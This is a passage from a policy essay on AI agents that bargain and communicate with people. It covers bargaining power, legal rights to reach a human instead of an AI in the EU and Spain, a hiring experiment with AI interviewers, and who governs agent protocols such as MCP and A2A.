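But a better negotiator doesn't change anybody's fallback. If the owner's agent is as skilled as the guest's, and the guest has another deal worth £25, the Nash price is still £67.50. To raise it, the owner's agent would have to find another traveller. If it found one who would pay £70, the price would rise to £72.50. That works in August, but in February, when the town has more rooms than visitors, 40 guesthouses with excellent agents will compete for the same few travellers.

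Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that people can be unequal in whether they have an agent, how good their agents are and how many they have. Giving everyone a free agent would address only the first inequality. The debtor's free agent might face a much better one working for the lender, and Project Deal suggests that she wouldn't notice the difference. One proposal is to let agents bargain only with others of similar ability. This would protect her from a more skilful opponent, but the lender could still sue her if the two agents failed to agree.

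Small businesses might gain more by bargaining together. Suppose all 40 of the town's guesthouses threatened to leave the booking company at the same time, and losing them all would cost it £10,000 per guesthouse instead of £1,000. The Nash fee for each would fall from £14,500 to £10,000. Agents could make such a group much easier to organise, but competition law often forbids rivals to bargain jointly, so the owners might need an exemption first.

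## The right to reach a human instead of an AI agent

A debtor who is getting nowhere with her lender's agent may want to talk to a person. A "right to a human" could mean any of four things:

- Starting with a human: she can choose a person before she speaks to any AI.
- Transfer on request: the AI may answer first, but the lender must pass her to a person if she asks.
- Human review: the AI may handle the conversation and make a decision, but a person must reconsider the decision if she objects.
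- Refusal without loss: she can keep AI out of her dealings with the lender altogether and still get the same service on the same terms.

A transfer lets the debtor talk to a human, but perhaps one who has no power over her repayments. A review may change the decision without her ever speaking to anyone. A right to refuse the agent without loss demands the most of the lender, which would have to run a second service with no AI in it. People are subject to an agent's rules partly because they lose something by refusing to deal with it. This right would spare the debtor that loss, but a human employee might apply the same rules.

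### What the laws provide

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't cover a conversation that leads to no decision, so a debtor couldn't use it just to avoid talking to software.

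The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, also gives people who buy financial services online or by phone the right to deal with a human instead of a chatbot or similar tool. They can use this right before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. According to the text on EU Monitor, if an initial agreement leads to a series of later transactions, the right applies only to the initial agreement. It therefore helps borrowers more when they are choosing a loan than when they are repaying it.

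Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive also guarantees human intervention, and that the AI Act will require human oversight of AI that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the oversight requirement to December 2027. The requirement will not give applicants a right to speak to the person overseeing the AI.

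Spain has the most detailed rules on transfers to a human. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) forbids companies from offering only automated customer service. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity, transport and banking. It protects consumers who have bought something and some who haven't, such as those who have received a personalised offer or been signed up without their consent. According to the law firm Monlex, the law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

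Two US senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would let callers who reach an AI ask for a transfer to a person in the United States.

The EU had no general right to reach a human instead of an AI agent in June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported in July 2026 that shoppers would soon get one. The obvious place for it was the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November. The Commission's summary of the new rules lists manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation, among other things. It doesn't mention a right to a human, though its unspecified "horizontal measures" could include one.

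The proposed Digital Fairness Act might still help people reach a human when a company already offers one. It would ban any trader's website from deceiving or manipulating consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and this could cover hiding the button for reaching a person. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after becoming law.

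| Law | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of significant decisions made by software alone | In force |
| EU directive on distance financial services | A human on request before the contract, and sometimes after it | Applies since 19 June |
| Spain's customer service law | Transfer on request at any point, including the start | In force, but companies have until 28 December to adapt |
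| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Transfer on request to a person in the United States | Bill introduced in July 2025 |
| Digital Fairness Act | No right to a human among the main rules in its summary | Proposal |

None of these would let a customer avoid AI altogether. They also do little for the guesthouse owner, who runs a business and is not a customer of the company whose agents write to the guesthouse.

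### What happens after someone asks

Suppose the Spanish rules on transfers applied to the debtor's lender. She could ask for a person from the main menu or at any later point. The person would have to answer in real time and identify themselves, and the lender couldn't cut her off for waiting too long. If she was still unhappy, she could ask for a supervisor, who would have to take over during the same call or, if that took more than three minutes, ring her back that working day.

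Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". Read literally, this target is loose. A company could meet it if, out of 100 callers, 60 waited one minute and 35 waited six, because those 95 would wait 2.8 minutes on average. The other five could wait an hour.

A quick answer also doesn't help if the person who gives it can't change anything. If the lender's 12-month limit on repayment plans binds the employee as well as the agent, the debtor will wait three minutes and get the same answer. Spain requires companies to train their staff and to answer every point a customer raises, without generic replies. But the lender might comply by explaining that 12 months is its policy.

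European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance on Article 22 that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

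A regulator could test whether human reviewers really check an AI's decisions by looking at how often they overturn them. If reviewers upheld 1,000 decisions out of 1,000, the AI might be excellent, or the reviewers might have had only 30 seconds for each case. To help find out which, the regulator could add 20 decisions it knew to be wrong and count how many the reviewers caught.

The guesthouse owner also needs to reach a person with the right authority. A traveller who came to the phone could cancel only her own enquiry. Someone at the travel company who could limit its agents to ten enquiries a day would be much more useful.

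### What job applicants chose

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI identified itself at the start and said that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision.

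Of the 13,079 applicants who chose, 78% picked the AI. The proportion was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those who came to an office. Convenience is a likely reason, since the AI could interview them straight away. The procedure may also have favoured the AI a little, because the AI rang applicants who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

Among applicants who had no choice of interviewer, 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by recruiters. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. In a survey, 3.3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by recruiters. Relatively few applicants answered the survey, so this difference is less certain than the difference in job offers. Jabarian and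 Henkel add in the 2026 version of the paper that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

These results support offering AI interviews, but they are weak grounds for abolishing human ones. More than 2,800 applicants chose a human interviewer. In the group that had to use the AI, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it, and another 7% ran into technical problems. Unless the firm offered those applicants another interview, they lost the chance of a job that some of them might have done well. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

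The experiment also doesn't show that people would accept a decision made by AI, because a human made every decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which an AI rejected applicants. Adding a review by a human manager improved the applicants' reactions to the employer. A right to human review may therefore matter even to people who are happy to be interviewed by software.

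### When asking for a human counts against someone

Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the firm's tests. In analytical skills, they averaged 47.5 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for those who chose a person. An employer that noticed this could treat choosing the AI as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains how Jabarian and Reshidi used data from the experiment to model what would happen if employers did this.

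If employers ignore which interviewer an applicant picks, applicants gain from having the choice, because they pick the one that makes them look better. If employers treat the pick as evidence, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. This holds even when applicants know employers are drawing conclusions from their choice.

The same thing could happen to borrowers. A lender might find that debtors who ask for a person are more likely to dispute what they owe, and start treating the request as a warning sign. A right to a human should therefore prevent companies from using the request against the person who makes it. Hiding the request from the staff who make decisions about that person would partly achieve this. In the experiment, recruiters handling remote applications couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or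 the firm had assigned it.

### Cost, speed and people who prefer AI

Human alternatives are expensive. A company that takes 10,000 calls a day needs about 45 employees working seven and a half hours each if a fifth of callers ask for a person and each conversation lasts ten minutes. It needs more to keep waits short at busy times. Customers who were content with the AI will probably pay part of the cost. Spain limits this problem by exempting most small businesses from having to offer a human.

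Automation doesn't always save as much work as it seems to, though. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. If people must check an AI's work, the organization is already paying for some of the staff time a human service would need.

Whether people prefer AI also depends on the alternatives. In a survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner in December 2023, 64% said they would rather companies didn't use AI in customer service. Respondents gave up nothing by saying this, whereas the job applicants who chose a human often had to wait longer for an interview. But the respondents' most common worry was that AI would make it harder to reach a person, so many people may like AI only when they can still switch to a human.

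Some customers need a person much more than others do. Someone with dementia may not be able to follow an agent's questions, and an agent may keep interrupting someone who stammers. In Spain, callers who are disabled or at least 65 get priority on the phone, and deaf callers can use text messages or sign-language video instead. A language barrier is a less reliable reason to insist on a human, since an agent that speaks Tamil may be more helpful to a Tamil speaker than an employee who doesn't.

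A company could save money by offering a human only to people with such needs, but it would then have to ask customers about their disabilities or take their word that they need one. Limiting the right by subject would be simpler. Few people need a human to tell them when a train leaves, but a mistake about a debtor's repayments could leave her unable to pay the rent.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can influence a company by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money, but managers have to work out why customers are leaving. Complaints can explain what is wrong, but they take more effort than leaving and are easier to ignore.

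Asking for a human is a limited form of exit. A debtor who reaches one gets away from the agent but not from the lender, and she gains no say in the agent's rules, which will be the same for the next debtor.

Her request does take some staff time. The lender can save that time by improving the agent or by making it harder to ask for a person, and the usual statistics may not distinguish between the two. In *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* (2026), the software company Unless explains that many support teams try to raise their "deflection rate", which measures how many enquiries never reach staff. The rate rises both when a chatbot solves a problem and when a customer gives up.

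A company learns more from requests for a human if it records when in the conversation people make them. Suppose 300 of a lender's 1,000 debtors ask for a person in a month. From that number alone, the lender learns only that the agent is unpopular. If the lender also knows that 240 of them asked just after the agent refused a repayment plan longer than 12 months, it knows which rule is causing trouble. It may still keep the rule, because shorter plans bring the money in sooner.

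Companies sometimes reverse decisions to rely on AI for customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that cutting costs had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs that year after introducing a voice bot. It withdrew the cuts when the staff union argued that calls were rising, but the bank's callers had no union to represent them.

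Spain's law gives customers some say in how companies serve them, as well as the right to reach a human. Companies must record the causes of dissatisfaction, publish an audited evaluation of their service, and work with consumer associations to maintain its quality. An association could ask a company why so many people were abandoning its agent at the same point. But the law exempts the financial sector from all three requirements because it has its own regulators, so a debtor's lender would not have to meet them.

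A human alternative can even weaken the pressure to improve an agent. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the railways could survive without them because the government covered the losses. Similarly, if a lender passes the debtors who object most persistently to human staff, it may hear few complaints about its agent, because the people still dealing with it are the least likely to object.

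## Who writes the technical protocols that AI agents use

A guesthouse owner who can't reach anyone at a travel company can still reply to its agent. Whether the reply has any effect depends partly on the agent protocol, the technical standard that the two sides share. Engineers could define a "stop" message that every agent recognises. Without one, the owner has to type "please stop" and hope that the agent takes notice.

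### What the protocols do

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data sources. If a guesthouse put its booking calendar online through MCP, a traveller's agent could check for a free room in June without emailing the owner.

Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 for agents that deal with one another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. If the owner had an agent to answer enquiries, a traveller's agent could find it through its card and ask it to hold a room.

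Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives sellers evidence that somebody authorised an agent's purchase. Its latest version covers payments that the user isn't there to approve, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. A traveller could authorise her agent to spend up to £120 on a room and let it pay while she slept. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025.

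### How a data field becomes a conduct norm

Under agency law, a third party often has to rely on appearances because the principal's instructions are private. With a signed payment instruction, the owner could see exactly what the traveller authorised. But an owner who can read "up to £120" has no reason to accept £80. The engineers who decide which parts of the instruction a seller sees therefore affect the price.

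In March 2026, A2A's designers added signed cards, which let an agent check whose card it is reading. The card describes the agent that receives a task, so the signature mainly protects a traveller from booking with a fake guesthouse. A guesthouse owner has the opposite problem of not knowing who sent the task. The owner's agent can demand credentials from the sender, but these needn't identify a person who will answer for a false booking.

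A protocol could require every message to name the company behind the agent, give a contact for the person responsible and accept "stop" as a reply. A developer whose agents annoy people has good reason to leave these features out unless they are compulsory and the receiving software rejects messages without them. The engineers who choose between "may" and "must" are therefore setting a norm for how agents behave, even though the specification looks purely technical.

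They also have to decide whether "stop" ends one conversation or covers all of a company's agents, and whether the owner can set a daily limit instead. A limit of ten enquiries a day would cut the owner's three hours of replies to 30 minutes. But if two of the 60 enquiries would have led to bookings worth £300 each, and the ten that get through are random, the owner would lose £500 a day on average. It would be better if agents could show that a traveller had already authorised a payment, so that the owner could answer those enquiries first.

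### The Agentic AI Foundation

MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2025) set up in December 2025. Its eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Techzine, a Governing Board handles strategy, budget and membership policy, while a Technical Committee handles projects.

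Influence depends heavily on the membership fee. The Agentic AI Foundation charges Platinum members $350,000 and guarantees each a board seat, but all eight Platinum places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. A firm with fewer than 100 employees can join for $10,000, or $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation. This membership lets it join working groups but doesn't include a board seat. Approved charities, universities and public bodies can join free as Associates, without a vote.

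The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists seven people from Platinum companies and one from Shopify, who represents the Gold members. The Technical Committee has one member from each Platinum company, with Anthropic's representative as chair. Nalley (2026) says in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that outsiders can watch the committee's meetings. Members of every tier can join the seven working groups, which include one on identity and trust and another on commerce.

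In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members. That announcement and one from May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) together name 101 new members, most of which sell software or computing services. They include start-ups, but these build tools for agents rather than regularly having to answer them. Consumer Reports, an Associate member, appears to be the only consumer organisation among the 101, and none appears to be a trade body for small hotels, restaurants or shops. The two lists cover only a third of the membership, so such a body may have joined at another time.

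Some members have commercial reasons to speak for the people agents contact. Cloudflare sells website owners protection from bots, and Shopify's customers are merchants. But Shopify wants agents to buy from those merchants, and neither company earns money by saving a guesthouse owner three hours of email.

Charities can buy more influence if they are rich enough. When the Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member in September, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) presented this as a way to bring in the needs of underserved communities. The Gates Foundation can easily afford that tier, having provided more than $8.4 billion in charitable support in 2025. A debt charity would probably have to join as an Associate.

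The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project itself decides what goes into the protocol. In 2025 the project introduced a procedure that lets anyone propose a change, and maintainers choose which proposals to sponsor (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Eight Core Maintainers discuss and vote on proposals every two weeks. Two of them are Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision. The project gives these positions to individuals and reserves none for companies, although several current holders work for large AI developers.

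Under the Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder*, becoming a Core Maintainer normally requires at least six months as a maintainer or in an equivalent position. The owner could therefore suggest a "stop" message for free but could not vote on it.

### Payments, the internet and the web

Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. The alliance is developing it further in a working group that Mastercard and Visa chair (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Only board members may chair working groups, and only board members and Sponsors may vote in them (FIDO Alliance, *Become a Member*). A firm with up to 100 employees can become an Associate for $3,250 a year, but Associates can't join working groups.

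Large businesses that agents buy from have more influence. CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, is one of three companies chairing another FIDO group, which works on how users authorise agents.

Engineers are developing Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to sign their requests, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF has no members, and its mailing lists are free to join. The chairs of each working group judge whether there is "rough consensus" rather than holding a binding vote. Rough consensus means that the group has considered the serious objections, even if some people still disagree.

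In July 2026, participants at an IETF meeting in Vienna discussed whether to form a working group on communication between agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a show of hands in which 154 people favoured forming the group and 51 opposed it. However, 124 thought its proposed scope was wrong and 38 thought it was right. The people who presented the plans worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba.

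One of their examples was a traveller who wants to cancel a hotel but keep the flight, which requires a message from the traveller's side to the hotel. A hotel that wants an agent to stop writing to it needs a message it can send to the agent.

Some participants did raise problems that matter to recipients. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that records of an agent's actions are useful only if somebody can identify who was responsible for them, which is difficult once the agent's temporary credentials have expired. Altanai Bisht objected to a plan to exclude the security of agents' behaviour from the group's work, arguing that a protocol could help applications detect fake calls.

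The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has free community groups on agents that anyone can join. Their reports aren't official standards, which come from working groups that are mainly for paying members and invited experts. After the Agentic AI Foundation published its fees, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model". In *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, Cornejo (2025) pointed out that W3C also charges fees and said they mostly pay for administrative staff. That is a fair defence of charging members, but it doesn't explain why those who pay most should have the most votes.

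### Public bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026. NIST usually publishes voluntary guidance and asks for comments first, so the owner could respond without joining anything. It has also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate, which gives it no vote.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies send experts and cast the votes, and larger countries' votes count for more. A guesthouse owner in Cornwall would go through the British body, BSI, most likely as the nominee of a trade association. These standards deal mainly with high-risk AI systems rather than how an AI booking agent should contact a guesthouse.

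| Forum | Cheapest way to take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Free for approved non-profits, otherwise from $5,000 | A board with seven Platinum representatives and one Gold |
| MCP project | Free | Core Maintainers, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto |
| FIDO Alliance | $3,250 for a small Associate, without access to working groups | Board members and Sponsors in working groups |
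| IETF | Free by email | Chairs judge rough consensus |
| W3C community groups | Free | Participants, but they can't issue official standards |
| CEN and CENELEC | Through a national body | National bodies, with weighted votes |

Even free participation takes time. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* lists documents related to the proposed group, and five of them total 132 pages. At two minutes a page, the owner would need more than four hours to read them. Few hoteliers would guess from the title of one, *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, that it might concern them.

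Work on agents is also spread across several forums. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* proposes coordinating with outside projects through people who take part in both. Google can send staff to every forum, but a small trade association would struggle to cover one.

### Ways to represent the people agents contact

The EU already pays for some outsiders to take part in standard-setting. A 2012 regulation requires the European standards bodies to encourage consumers, small businesses, workers and environmental groups to participate, and allows the EU to fund organisations that represent them. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers, can join technical committees and comment on drafts, but they can't vote in CEN or CENELEC.

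Paying specialists deals well with the lack of expertise, because they can follow the drafts for years. It needn't cost much. A tenth of the Platinum members' fees to the Agentic AI Foundation would come to $280,000 a year, perhaps enough for two specialists. If the companies could withdraw the money whenever they disliked the advice, the specialists might become cautious. The foundation could reduce that risk by committing the money for five years and letting an independent body choose the specialists.

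ANEC would represent the debtor or the recipient of unwanted sales pitches well, but not necessarily the guesthouse owner, because travellers are consumers too and benefit when their agents write to 40 guesthouses. Small Business Standards, which the EU also funds, would be a more natural ally for the owner. The Agentic AI Foundation may overlook this conflict between consumers and small businesses if it thinks Consumer Reports can speak for everyone outside the industry.

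Public comment is easy for organisers to run, but it mostly attracts companies that already follow the work. MCP's rules allow as little as five days for comments on changes to how the project governs itself, and an owner in high season would probably miss that window. A short summary of each proposal that affects strangers would help more than extra time to read the full draft. W3C expects its working groups to respond to the comments they receive, which makes awkward ones harder to ignore.

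The Agentic AI Foundation reserves a seat for its Gold members and lets them fill it. It could do the same for Associates, but that might not help the owner. Most of the 30 Associates in the May and October announcements are universities, laboratories, public bodies or technology foundations, and they would probably elect one of their own. A seat for small businesses that agents contact would be better, if a hotel chain couldn't take it. Whoever held the seat could still lose every vote, so a right to delay decisions on identity and "stop" messages until the board had published its reasons might help more.

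A paid panel of owners chosen by lot would be cheap for companies of this size and harder for a hotel chain or trade body to dominate. The owners could easily say whether a "stop" should last a week or a year, though they couldn't choose a method of signing messages. The company that wrote the briefing could still influence them, for example by leaving out the option of a daily limit.

Complaint data would take the least of the owner's time. If email providers and booking services published how many "stop" messages each company's agents received, a committee might learn that one company got 20 per 1,000 enquiries and another got two. The committee could then find out what the second company was doing differently. But the data would miss owners who kept quiet for fear of losing bookings, and companies might undercount complaints about themselves. Nobody could collect the data until a protocol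 included a "stop" message and identified the company behind each agent.

### The case for leaving protocols to engineers

Many engineers would say open technical bodies work because the people who build things make the decisions. David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, summed up the IETF's approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". A committee's requirement for a "stop" message has no effect unless someone writes software that obeys it. In Vienna, 137 people were willing to write or review documents, but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols.

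Companies that build agents can also work together quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released a shared extension to MCP less than seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation began. The extension lets tools display forms and other interactive features inside a chat. Giving seats to hoteliers, lenders and debt charities might have delayed the extension without improving it.

On this view, legislatures should settle the social questions and engineers should work out how to comply. Email offers some support. A 2003 American law gave people a right to opt out of commercial email, the IETF published a standard for one-click unsubscribing in 2017, and Google began to require it from bulk senders in 2024. Engineers only had to design a way to use a right that legislators had already granted. But the process took 21 years, and an owner who loses 1,095 hours a year to agents would lose nearly 23,000 hours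 in that time.

The division of labour makes sense for most of what these groups do. Guesthouse owners and most legislators have nothing useful to say about how an agent should resume a broken connection. But a few features determine whether a stranger can identify an agent or make it stop, and for those the division makes less sense. Engineers can't leave them to a legislature, because they have to release something in the meantime, and a protocol without a "stop" message already favours whoever sent the agent. A legislature could require one later, but by then thousands of companies might have to change their software.
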